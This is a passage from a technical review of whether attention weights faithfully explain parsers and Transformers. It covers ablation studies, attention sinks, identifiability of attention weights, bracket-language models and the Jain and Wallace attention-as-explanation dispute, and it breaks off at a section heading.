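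A trained parser's contextual vectors may contain a good deal of information about the surrounding text. Gaddy and colleagues froze their trained encoder and taught a new scoring network to predict, from the vector for a phrase, the label of the larger phrase around it. The new network was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for guessing from the phrase's own label.

### Switching off attention in a trained parser

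Kitaev and Klein (2018), in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder*, took a parser much like Gaddy and colleagues' and replaced its LSTM with eight layers of attention, each with eight heads. Information can move between words in this encoder only through attention, so switching attention off tests a mechanism the parser cannot easily do without.

They gave each word a vector in two halves, one for content (the word and its part of speech) and one for its position in the sentence. An attention head scores a pair of words by multiplying a query vector q from one by a key vector k from the other, and with the halves kept apart, the score is a sum of two terms:

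$$q \cdot k = q^{(c)} \cdot k^{(c)} + q^{(p)} \cdot k^{(p)}$$

The content term lets a noun attend to an adjective wherever it is. The position term lets a word attend to the one before it, whatever that word is. Kitaev and Klein took a trained parser and set one term or the other to zero in some or all of its layers:

| Layers with content attention | Layers with position attention | F1 |
|---|---|---|
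| 1–8 | 1–8 | 93.15 |
| none | 1–8 | 90.84 |
| 1–8 | none | 72.45 |
| 1–4 | 1–8 | 91.77 |
| 5–8 | 1–8 | 92.82 |

The parser lost 20.70 points without position attention but only 2.31 without content attention, and content attention mattered more in the later layers. Even without content attention, the vectors that attention mixes represent the words. The parser can combine "red" and "tomatoes" because they are next to each other, then use the combined vector to determine that "red" describes "tomatoes".

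Kitaev and Klein had also trained a parser with position attention only, using an earlier design that did not keep the two halves apart. Its F1 was just 0.27 points below that design's 92.67. This parser's attention weights depend only on position, so any two sentences of the same length have identical heat maps.

Suppose a head in that parser always links the fourth word to the third. In "Tom likes red tomatoes," the heat map would show a noun attending to its adjective. In "Tom never eats tomatoes," the same cell would show a noun attending to its verb. Both grammatical interpretations are plausible, but neither explains the weight, which depends only on word position.

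A parser trained without content attention lost 0.27, while a parser trained with it lost more than eight times as much when that attention was removed. The smaller loss shows only that another parser can manage without content attention, not that the trained parser hardly uses it. The two designs also differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Kitaev and Klein's limited-window experiments give a cleaner comparison, because the design stays the same. In the strict version, a word can attend only to words within a certain distance. The relaxed version exempts four tokens: the first and last words, and the start and stop tokens around the sentence. These can attend to any word, and any word can attend to them.

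| Maximum distance | Strict, after training | Relaxed, after training | Strict, retrained | Relaxed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.65 | 89.82 | 92.74 | 92.94 |
| 10 | 89.83 | 92.20 | 92.92 | 93.00 |
| 20 | 92.48 | 92.91 | 93.06 | 93.17 |
| no limit | 93.15 | 93.15 | 93.15 | 93.15 |

A strict limit of 5 lowered the trained parser's score by 11.50 points, but lowered a retrained parser's score by only 0.41. Retraining helps this much partly because the limit applies to each layer separately. With a limit of 10 and eight layers, information can still travel about 80 words in several steps.

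Kitaev and Klein conclude that long-distance attention is essential for the best accuracy, but the results from the retrained parsers support this only weakly. The differences are a few tenths of a point at most, and one parser with a limited window scored 93.17, slightly above the parser with no limit.

The losses without retraining are much larger, but they may not measure dependence accurately either. Some of the 20.70-point loss may occur because the later layers receive vectors unlike those in training, a problem Bastings and Filippova raised about erasure. As a partial remedy, Kadem and Zheng describe replacing a head's output with its average over many inputs instead of with zero.

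They also point out that later components can compensate for a disabled one, even without retraining, in which case the measured loss understates how much the parser relies on the disabled component. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* found that several heads in language models contributed to each change of sentence structure and no single head was a bottleneck, which makes such compensation likely in those models.

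### Attention that rests on the start token

Kitaev and Klein added the relaxed windows after noticing that some attention heads almost always attend to the start token, which doesn't represent a word. They suggested that the parser might use that position to collect information about the whole sentence, or that a head might attend to it when the pattern the head has learned to detect is absent.

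If the second explanation is right, the 81.65 in the table reflects more than the loss of distant words. Under a strict limit of 5, a word in the middle of a long sentence cannot attend to the start token. The weights must still add up to 1, so the softmax moves the weight to nearby words and mixes in vectors that the head would normally leave out. The relaxed window recovers 8.17 of the 11.50 lost points, so much of the damage may have come from this mixing rather than from the loss of distant words. But the relaxed window also reopens three other positions, so the first explanation would predict a recovery too.

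A token that attracts a large share of attention despite having little meaning is now called an attention sink. Researchers have studied sinks in language and image models, not parsers, but their work is relevant to both of Kitaev and Klein's explanations. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to the language model Llama 405B goes to the start token.

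They also examined one head in another language model, Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Each attention weight multiplies a token's value vector, which is shortest for the start token and longest for the apostrophe. As in Kohita and colleagues' parser, a difference in vector length can matter more than a difference in weight, so the token with the largest weight can contribute the least.

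*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks force a model to behave this way. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding words at a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Suppose it puts noticeable weight on ordinary words where the output should be zero. The second position sees only the start token and one word, so words can't cancel each other out there, and the output can be close to zero only if the model turns ordinary words into vectors close to zero. The model then cannot produce their average at the trigger.

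The weight therefore has to go to the start token. For a model with one attention layer and a small enough error, Ran-Milo shows that with high probability

$$\alpha_{i,1} \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

at every position i except the trigger, where α<sub>i,1</sub> is the weight on the start token and ε can be as small as one likes. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer at some position. A model whose weights do not have to add up to 1 can solve the same task with no weight on the start token, so the cause is the softmax.

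Other sinks do pass on information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found both kinds in image models, and their two categories are close to Kitaev and Klein's two explanations. The heat maps look alike for both kinds, but setting the sink's value vector to zero made little difference when a head used the sink to do nothing and a large difference when it used the sink to send the same vector to many positions.

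Even a sink of the second kind may reveal little about the particular input. Fesser and colleagues found that replacing its value vector with the one from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary vector. The model depended on the sink's value vector, but largely the same vector worked for every image. If some heads in Kitaev and Klein's parser work this way, their attention to the start token could strongly affect accuracy while carrying little information about the sentence.

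Two further results show how easy it is to misjudge a sink by interfering with it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in the language model Mistral-7B, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than switching off the head, at least in the layers tested. A strict window does something similar in Kitaev and Klein's parser. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from earlier findings that many heads that attend to the start token may be expendable, even though removing the token itself can badly damage the model.

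The size of a head's output is a better guide than its attention weights to whether the head is doing anything. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues compared twelve ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 language models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025). On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads, selected separately for each input, and keep accuracy on a multiple-choice exam within 1% of the original. The best criterion for eight of the models was the average length of a head's output vectors relative to those of other heads in its layer. Looking only for heavy attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average.

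The weights in Liu and Zhang's parser must also add up to 1 at every action, even when the decoder state alone already determines the action. Some dark cells might therefore mark words whose vectors have no effect. An experimenter could check this by setting the vector for the word with the darkest cell to zero, keeping the weights fixed, and seeing whether the action probabilities change.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

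Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a heat map may pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. They show this for three common criteria, which apply to any explanation that gives each input a number. Infidelity measures how badly those numbers predict the change in the model's score when the inputs change. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the highest-ranked inputs remain, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those inputs are removed, so a large drop is good.

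Their example is a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations, taking the two highest-ranked inputs of each for the last two criteria:

| Numbers given to the four inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
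| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, yet the two inputs it ranks highest are almost useless by themselves. The third gives its highest numbers to the last two inputs. Removing either of them alone lowers the score by only 2 or 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, as happens when each can replace the other. An experimenter who deleted one word at a time from a parser's input would miss a pair of words like this.

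Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements are not simply measurement errors, because the criteria test different claims. Highlighting two inputs could mean that the decision depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. This view is reasonable, and it makes whoever writes the caption responsible for stating which claim the heat map is meant to support. Some results are still more trustworthy than others, and Shanklin and colleagues also mention that unfamiliar inputs can cause distortion.

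Their framework covers tests that change a fixed model's input, so it leaves out tests that retrain the model, such as Falenska and Kuhn's ablations and Kitaev and Klein's retrained windows. Retraining tests support claims about what information a parser of a certain design needs, whereas "Jones dominates the prediction" is a claim about one decision by one trained parser.

For such a decision, the first two tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can easily give different results. In the running example, the contextual vectors of "red" and "tomatoes" might be enough to make Liu and Zhang's parser choose LEFT-ARC(amod), so a heat map with dark cells on both words would score well on sufficiency. But if the decoder state already held the same information, the parser would still choose LEFT-ARC(amod) without those vectors, and the heat map would score badly on comprehensiveness.

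## Why the weights alone do not fix the explanation

A large attention weight can be misleading because the parser may use information that bypasses attention. Even if everything relevant passes through the weighted sum, the word with the largest weight may contribute little to the decision, because the sum also depends on the vectors being weighted.

### Three weights and one margin

Take the running example just before step 6, and suppose that attention covers only the three words on the stack. The margin is the score of LEFT-ARC(amod) minus the score of its closest rival, say RIGHT-ARC, so the parser chooses LEFT-ARC(amod) if the margin is above zero. Suppose also that each word's vector pushes the margin by a fixed amount, and that the attention weight scales this push:

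| Word | Weight | Push on the margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomatoes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| red | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| likes | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The contributions add up to a margin of 0.39, and "red" accounts for about three quarters of it. A heat map shows only the column of weights, so its darkest cell would be the one for "tomatoes".

If the weights were instead almost 0 for "tomatoes", 0.146 for "red" and 0.854 for "likes", the margin would be 0.146 × 1.5 + 0.854 × 0.2, which is again 0.39. The parser would make the same choice by the same margin, but the darkest cell would be on "likes", a word that is not part of the arc.

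These are two of infinitely many solutions, because three unknown weights have to satisfy only two equations:

$$a_{tomatoes} + a_{red} + a_{likes} = 1$$

$$0.1\,a_{tomatoes} + 1.5\,a_{red} + 0.2\,a_{likes} = 0.39$$

Among the solutions with no negative weights, the weight on "tomatoes" can be anything from 0 to 0.79 and the weight on "likes" anything from 0 to 0.85. The weight on "red" can only vary from 0.15 to 0.21, and "red" makes the largest contribution in every solution. So the uniqueness claim can fail badly even when the same word always contributes most.

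That answer depends on what "contributed" means. Setting the vector for "tomatoes" to zero while keeping the weights lowers the margin by 0.07. Excluding "tomatoes" from the softmax instead raises the other two weights to 0.67 and 0.33, and the margin rises to 1.07. Excluding "red" in the same way lowers the margin to 0.11. By this second test, "tomatoes" has the larger effect, because its heavy weight was reducing the contribution of "red".

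If n weights must add up to 1, n − 1 of them can be chosen freely. Each further independent number that has to stay the same removes one free choice, so 20 words and one margin leave 18. Only one set of weights is possible once there are as many independent equations as weights. In the example, also keeping the margin over SHIFT the same would be enough. If the whole summed vector has to stay the same, each of its entries supplies an equation, and the weights of a short sentence are normally unique. If only the action has to stay the same and there are at least two words, some other weighting always produces that action.

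### The length and direction of the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a correction that takes the vectors into account. An attention head in a Transformer transforms each input vector x before adding it to the sum. With the transformation written as f(x), word i adds the vector α<sub>i</sub>f(x<sub>i</sub>), and its length is

$$\lVert \alpha_i f(x_i) \rVert = \alpha_i \lVert f(x_i) \rVert$$

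They recommend looking at this length instead of the weight α<sub>i</sub>. In Liu and Zhang's parser, the counterpart of f(x<sub>i</sub>) would be the contextual vector h<sub>i</sub> multiplied by the block of W<sub>dec</sub> that applies to its segment.

In a test on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages, the lengths of the vectors that the attention weights multiply typically varied by about 22% around their average within a head, which would not change most heat maps much. But for the marker that separates two texts, large weights tended to go with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). This explains why Clark and colleagues found that changing the large weights on this marker barely affected BERT's output. The correlation was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and almost absent for all other tokens (−0.06). So if parsers resemble BERT in this respect, the heat map cells most likely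 to look too dark are those for punctuation and special markers.

Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no smaller. BERT apparently limits the contribution of words like "the" by shortening their vectors, and a plot of the weights does not show this.

Length is still an incomplete measure, because vectors can cancel each other out. Suppose "tomatoes" and "likes" each have a weight of 0.4 and their vectors are equally long but point in opposite directions. Together they add nothing, and "red" determines the output alone with a weight of 0.2, however short its vector is. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add a factor for direction:

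$$c_i = \alpha_i \cdot \frac{\lVert v_i \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \cdot \cos(o, v_i)$$

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the transformed vector of token i and o is the output. Their cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions add up to 1, but some can be negative.

Cunningham and Cirone compared these measures on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. To test comprehensiveness, they set the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Ranking by contribution did best, followed by weight times length and then raw attention weight. They never removed attention sinks in their main comparison, so the poor result for raw weights does not come from sinks alone. Still, the gap between weight and contribution is clearest at sinks.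 In several models that process images and text, *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length.

Even this measure does not isolate what favours one parser action over another, and neither does gradient impact on a single action's score. The pushes in the three-word example do isolate this, but in Liu and Zhang's parser a researcher could only estimate them, because the non-linear function g comes between the weighted sums and the scores.

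### When the output determines the weights

Brunner and colleagues asked when different weights can leave the whole output vector of an attention head unchanged. They call weights identifiable if the output determines them uniquely. Suppose there are n tokens, and the head works with value vectors of d<sub>v</sub> numbers each. The transformed vectors then span at most d<sub>v</sub> dimensions, so at least n − d<sub>v</sub> independent changes to the weights cancel out in the sum. The weights must also add up to 1, which leaves at least

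$$n - d_v - 1$$

If n is greater than d<sub>v</sub> + 1, there are always other attention weights that give the same output. Some of them have no negative weights, because a softmax makes every original weight positive, and a small enough step in a direction that preserves the output keeps them all positive. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) proves a result with the same condition for language models with long inputs.

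If one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, as in the parser studied by Ma and colleagues, there is little room to change the weights without changing the weighted sum. Most changes that preserve the sum would soon make a small weight negative. A large change has to move weight from the dominant word to the others, and this preserves the sum only if the dominant word's vector is a weighted average of the other words' vectors.

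In the BERT model that Brunner and colleagues used, d<sub>v</sub> is 64, and they found no freedom to vary the weights in texts of fewer than 64 tokens. Few sentences are that long, so the theorem is a weak objection to a heat map of a single sentence, at least for parsers whose attention heads have 64-dimensional vectors. The weights in the three-word example can vary for a different reason. The example fixes only one margin, and a decision between a few actions constrains the weights far less than a whole vector does.

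As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the three-word example, the same operation on the margin gives 0.017 for "tomatoes", 0.254 for "red" and 0.034 for "likes" from either set of weights. These numbers no longer add up to 1, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose values are never negative and add up to 1.

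In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that Brunner and colleagues count alternative weights that the attention head may be unable to produce. If the head's queries and keys have d<sub>k</sub> numbers each, its table of scores can have a rank of at most d<sub>k</sub>, and some alternative weights would need a higher rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention is more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, though still not always unique. Their objection matters to someone who wants to know what else this head could have computed, but less to an experimenter who inserts new weights by hand, as researchers have done with text classifiers.

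The freedom shrinks further if a second model must match the first on every input instead of one. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that if a model has one attention layer, its outputs on all possible inputs determine its attention heads. (Heads that always have identical weights count as one.) Research on matching brackets shows that this does not hold for slightly larger models, even on a very simple language, so a parser's behaviour on all sentences may not determine its attention.

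### Brackets and a stack

A Dyck language consists of correctly nested brackets of one or more types. "[()]" belongs to the language with round and square brackets, but "([)]" does not. A program can check a string with a stack much like a parser's. It puts each opening bracket on the stack, and each closing bracket must match the top item and removes it:

| Bracket read | Stack afterwards | Closing bracket that may come next |
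|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | ) |
| [ | ( [ | ] |
| ] | ( | ) |
| ) | (empty) | none |

The depth is the number of brackets on the stack. Researchers often cap it because people rarely nest clauses very deeply. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) caps it at D, so a stack with room for D items is enough.

Researchers train a Transformer on such strings to predict which brackets can come next. The model has no stack, but it could use attention to find the last bracket still open. In the third row of the table, the model has just read "]", and the last open bracket is "(". If all its attention at that point went to "(", a heat map would show the bracket that would be at the top of a stack.

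Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, found stack-like attention in models with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They counted a model's attention as compatible with a stack if, at every closing bracket that left at least one bracket open, at least one head put its largest weight on the last open bracket. Models with a special start symbol met this test on all strings of the lengths used in training, up to 50 brackets. On longer strings, compatibility and accuracy had a positive correlation of about 0.9 or more.

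The same experiments included a counterexample. Without the start symbol, the model for two bracket types had almost no compatibility on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, yet its accuracy there was close to perfect. It did the task another way, which worked only on short strings. At 76 to 100 brackets, it got 14.5% of the strings right, compared with 93.3% for the model with the start symbol. Ebrahimi and colleagues' results therefore left open whether a model needs stack-like attention to handle long strings.

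### How matched brackets cancel out

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that attention weights alone are not enough to explain what a network uses. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component of a network in isolation, such as the attention of one layer.

The analysis covers a two-layer Transformer with a simplified first layer, which turns each bracket into a vector e that depends only on the bracket's type and depth. Attention in the second layer takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a further network uses the sum to predict the next bracket. Once a pair of brackets has closed, it does not affect what can follow, so their vectors should cancel out in the sum.

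Let s(x, q) be the attention score of an earlier bracket x when the model has just read bracket q. The balance condition is

$$s(o, q) - s(c, q) = s(o, q') - s(c, q')$$

for every opening bracket o with its partner c, and for any two closing brackets q and q′. In words, the gap between the scores of two partners must not depend on which closing bracket the model has just read. Wen and colleagues write the condition with the matrices W<sub>K</sub> and W<sub>Q</sub>, which produce the keys and queries:

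$$(e_o - e_c)^{\top} W_K^{\top} W_Q\, (e_q - e_{q'}) = 0$$

If the gap between two scores is constant, the ratio between their weights is constant too. Suppose "[" always gets twice the weight of its partner "]". If the vector for "]", before weighting, is twice as long as the vector for "[" and points in the opposite direction, the pair always adds zero to the sum.

This condition does not require the large weights to be in any particular place. Uniform attention satisfies it, because every gap is zero when all scores are equal. After "( [ ]", the start symbol and the three brackets each have a weight of 1/4. The vectors for "[" and "]" are opposites, and the start symbol can have a vector of zero, so the sum is a quarter of the vector for "(". The network then rescales the sum to a standard length, which removes the factor of a quarter and leaves a vector that identifies the open bracket.

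The method also works with several open brackets. If "( [" is followed by a pair that opens and closes, the vectors of that pair cancel, and the sum contains the vectors of the first "(" and of "[". Each combination of type and depth has its own direction, and the vector of the latest bracket, which the network adds back in, gives the current depth. The later layers can use this to find the open bracket at depth 2 and predict "]". One vector contains the entire stack, even though the heat map is an even grey. Something similar may have helped Liu and Zhang's parser, whose accuracy was only half a point lower with averaged vectors than with learned weights.

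The balance condition is also provably necessary. Suppose each closed pair left a remainder of length 0.01, always in the same direction, while the open bracket's vector had length 1. After 1,000 closed pairs of the same kind, the remainders would add up to a length of 10. Rescaling the sum would shrink the open bracket's share to about a tenth, and more pairs would shrink it toward zero. Eventually the model could no longer identify which bracket was open, so it could not be right for inputs of every length.

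This proof assumes that the model predicts perfectly on strings of any length and that every bracket's vector adds something to the sum. Wen and colleagues prove a weaker version for a model that is trained on strings of limited length and predicts them almost perfectly. In that version, the remainder can be at most proportional to 1/N, where N is the length of the strings. The converse proof, that balance is enough, needs a six-layer network after attention, which may be able to use attention patterns that a simpler network could not.

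### What trained models do

To test whether training finds the other solutions that the proof says exist, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with a single attention head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested at most four deep. Every model could predict a closing bracket from everything before it with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention heat maps did not look like a stack. The maps changed with the learning rate, the way the model encoded positions, and even the random numbers used to start training.

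To measure this, they trained each kind of model from 40 random starting points and compared the heat maps for one string of 16 brackets. The measure was the sum of the squared differences between corresponding cells:

| Heat maps compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Standard models with encoded positions | 2.20 |
| Standard models without encoded positions | 2.27 |
| Models with a simplified first layer | 0.24 |
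| Random weights | 2.85 |

Standard models that did equally well on the task had attention patterns that differed almost as much as random heat maps do. In the models with a simplified first layer, training led to nearly the same attention each time. Whether training produces the different attention patterns that the mathematics allows therefore depends on how much the rest of the network can vary.

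The number of attention heads may explain some of the disagreement with Ebrahimi and colleagues. Their models had four heads in the layer they examined, and they counted a model as stack-like if even one head matched. Wen and colleagues' main models had only one head, which also had to do whatever else the task required.

Balance predicted how well the models handled long strings better than a stack-like appearance did. Wen and colleagues tested models with a simplified first layer on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the length in training. The more a model violated the balance condition, the worse it did. They then trained models with an added penalty for changing their predictions when closed pairs of brackets were put in front of a string. Violations fell and accuracy on long strings rose. This supports the theory, but the penalty acts on the predictions and not on the attention.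 It directly rewards a model for ignoring closed pairs, so some of the improvement could have come without better-balanced attention.

A heat map can't show whether a model's attention is balanced, because balance depends on whether the same ratio holds at every step and on the vectors that the weights multiply. Two models could have the same heat map for a string even if only one of them has vectors that cancel.

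Readable patterns can mislead as well. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Copying a bracket requires no information from other positions, and a Transformer can pass each bracket through the connections that go around its attention layers. Yet attention in one layer went to closing brackets, and in another it avoided one type of bracket. A reader could easily describe these patterns as steps in processing the nesting.

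Wen and colleagues prove their results on attention for two-layer models, though they argue that larger models have even more solutions. They accept that readable attention can emerge, but argue that one shouldn't expect it. They also say that their work does not contradict efforts to understand a particular model's circuits, the components that together produce a behaviour. Applying their results to parsers is also a large step, because a bracket shows its type and whether it opens or closes, while nothing in the word "red" indicates that it will attach to "tomatoes". A transition-based parser also already has a stack, so its attention need not reconstruct one.

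### Bracket models that do use the top of the stack

Later experiments found models that fit the stack-like picture very well. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer, but used 20 to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18. In the second layer, about 98% of the attention at a closing bracket went to the top of the stack.

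They then tested whether the models depended on that one weight. Setting it to zero lowered accuracy on distant pairs of brackets by 96.7 percentage points, while setting a random weight to zero lowered it by 1.4. The random weights are a weak control, because most were already close to zero. Removing a weight of 0.98 also makes the softmax increase the remaining weights about fiftyfold, which could disrupt any model.

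A second experiment is more convincing. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong partner for it. They then took the vector at the prediction position from a run on the original string and inserted it into the run on the changed string. Inserting it just before the second layer's attention corrected no predictions, while inserting it just after corrected all of them. As they point out, the later insertion had to work, because everything the model computes from there on is the same. But the failure of the earlier insertion shows that information about the opening bracket first reaches this position through the second layer's attention, which is almost entirely on that bracket.

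The size of the task may explain why these models differ from Wen and colleagues'. The solution with uniform attention needs a separate direction for every combination of type and depth. With two types and four depths, the 8 directions fit easily into vectors of 50 numbers. With 20 types and ten depths, it needs 200 directions, but Sharma and colleagues' vectors had at most 64 numbers. A model that picks out the top of the stack only has to pass on one bracket at a time. If this is the reason, readable attention should become more common as the number of types grows relative to the size of the vectors. Neither group tested this, and their training strings also differed in length.

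Sharma and colleagues repeated the test with simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. Removing the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four models. In the fourth, part of the computation took place in the first layer instead. Something similar happened in one of the bracket models, so the same training could lead to different mechanisms even in these simple tasks. The effect is much larger than Timkey and Linzen found when they redirected four attention heads in GPT-2. But these sentences came from a template that removed other clues to the subject's number, and the models had only one attention head per layer. Sharma and colleagues note that tasks with a single decisive word may favour concentrated attention. Many parsing decisions depend on at least two words.

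### Analyzing the whole network

A trained model can also have uniform attention and still be explained. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a trained Transformer into a program, remove the parts that have little effect, and check that what remains gives the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs. For a model trained on one type of bracket with a depth of at most four, the resulting program has four lines. Attention is uniform, so it gives the proportions of opening and closing brackets, which the next step compares. A closing bracket can follow if there have been more opening than closing brackets, and the string can end if the numbers are equal.

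The heat map of this model would be blank, but the program explains what the model does because it includes the step after attention. But with only one type of bracket, counting is enough, and the model doesn't have to track which bracket is on top of the stack. The models for depths of two and twelve gave the two kinds of bracket different weights, and their programs were more complicated. Across a wider set of simple languages, the method worked for 9 of the 14 models that could handle longer strings than those in training and for none of the 3 that couldn't.

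An account of the whole network may not be unique either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined small networks that compute logical functions and found several circuits in the same network that each reproduced its behaviour without error, some with more than one valid interpretation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of the same problem in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where searches on different inputs returned circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. If a circuit reproduces a parser's choice of LEFT-ARC, its components are therefore enough for that choice, but other components in the same parser might be enough as well.

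## Replacing the weights: the dispute that began with text classifiers

Very different weights can give the same output in theory, but the algebra does not show how often this happens in trained networks. Researchers have studied the question mainly in text classifiers, which give a whole text one label, such as "positive" for a film review. Jain and Wallace began the dispute in 2019 by comparing attention weights with other measures of importance and then replacing the weights. Almost all the evidence since then comes from classifiers and other models that are not parsers.

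### Attention compared with gradients and deletion

Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify texts, answer questions about a passage, and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their main design, a bidirectional LSTM produces the contextual vectors, attention combines them into a weighted sum, and a final layer makes the prediction. Liu and Zhang's parser works much the same way up to the weighted sum, but a classifier makes a single decision and has no decoder state. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also trained networks without an LSTM, in which each vector depends on only one word.

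"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. The first ranked words by gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second, called leave-one-out, ranked words by how much the output changed when each was deleted. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of all word pairs in the same order, so a τ of 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs.

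| Data set and task | Gradients, with LSTM | Gradients, without LSTM | Leave-one-out, with LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups: baseball or hockey? | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Anemia: acute or chronic, from hospital records? | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN: questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
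| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Average agreement between attention and gradients, calculated separately for each label, ranged across all the data sets from 0.08 to 0.47 with an LSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 without one. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the lower agreement, because it mixes words together before attention weighs them.

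They acknowledge that τ counts every pair of words, including pairs where neither word matters, and that attention might still rank the few most important words correctly. But irrelevant words were just as numerous in the networks without an LSTM, where agreement was much better.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports a more basic objection from later work that agreement is a poor test because it assumes the other ranking is nearly right. Jain and Wallace had a partial answer, which was that leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention on every data set but SNLI. Leave-one-out and gradients both measure what happens to the output when a word changes, which is what the dependence claim is about, so attention's low agreement with them does count against reading attention that way.

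### Shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights of trained networks and left everything else alone. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, attention was concentrated on "waste", in "what a waste of time", and the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The median change from shuffling was 0.006. Shuffling also made little difference to the output for many other texts, including some in which a single word had most of the weight.

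A small change in probability can correspond to a larger change in the score behind it. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6 before the final function converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Raising that score by half a point raises the probability only to about 0.016, while the same increase would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.62. The weights may therefore have had some influence on the score for this review, though too little to come close to changing the classification.

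In a second experiment, they searched for adversarial weights, meaning weights as different as possible from the original α that leave the output almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}', \hat{y}) \leq \varepsilon$$

The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the output. For a classifier with two labels, it is the change in probability, and Jain and Wallace allowed a change of up to 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are, from 0 if they are identical to 0.69 if no word has weight in both. In the running example, reversing the made-up stack weights, so that "Tom" gets 0.64 and "tomatoes" 0.03, produces a JSD of 0.38. Moving all the weight to "Tom" produces 0.63.

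For many texts, they found weights that were almost as far from the originals as possible but barely changed the output. In the film review, they could move the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and still get an output of 0.01. The main exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital records. When the network recognized the disease, changing the weights usually changed the output, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

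Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the verdict on the review. The experiment shows that the verdict did not depend on the weight being on "waste", but it may still have depended on the word itself, because the LSTM may have passed information from "waste" into the vector for "was". The adversarial weights would then draw on the same evidence from another position.

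### Would a trained network use the other weights?

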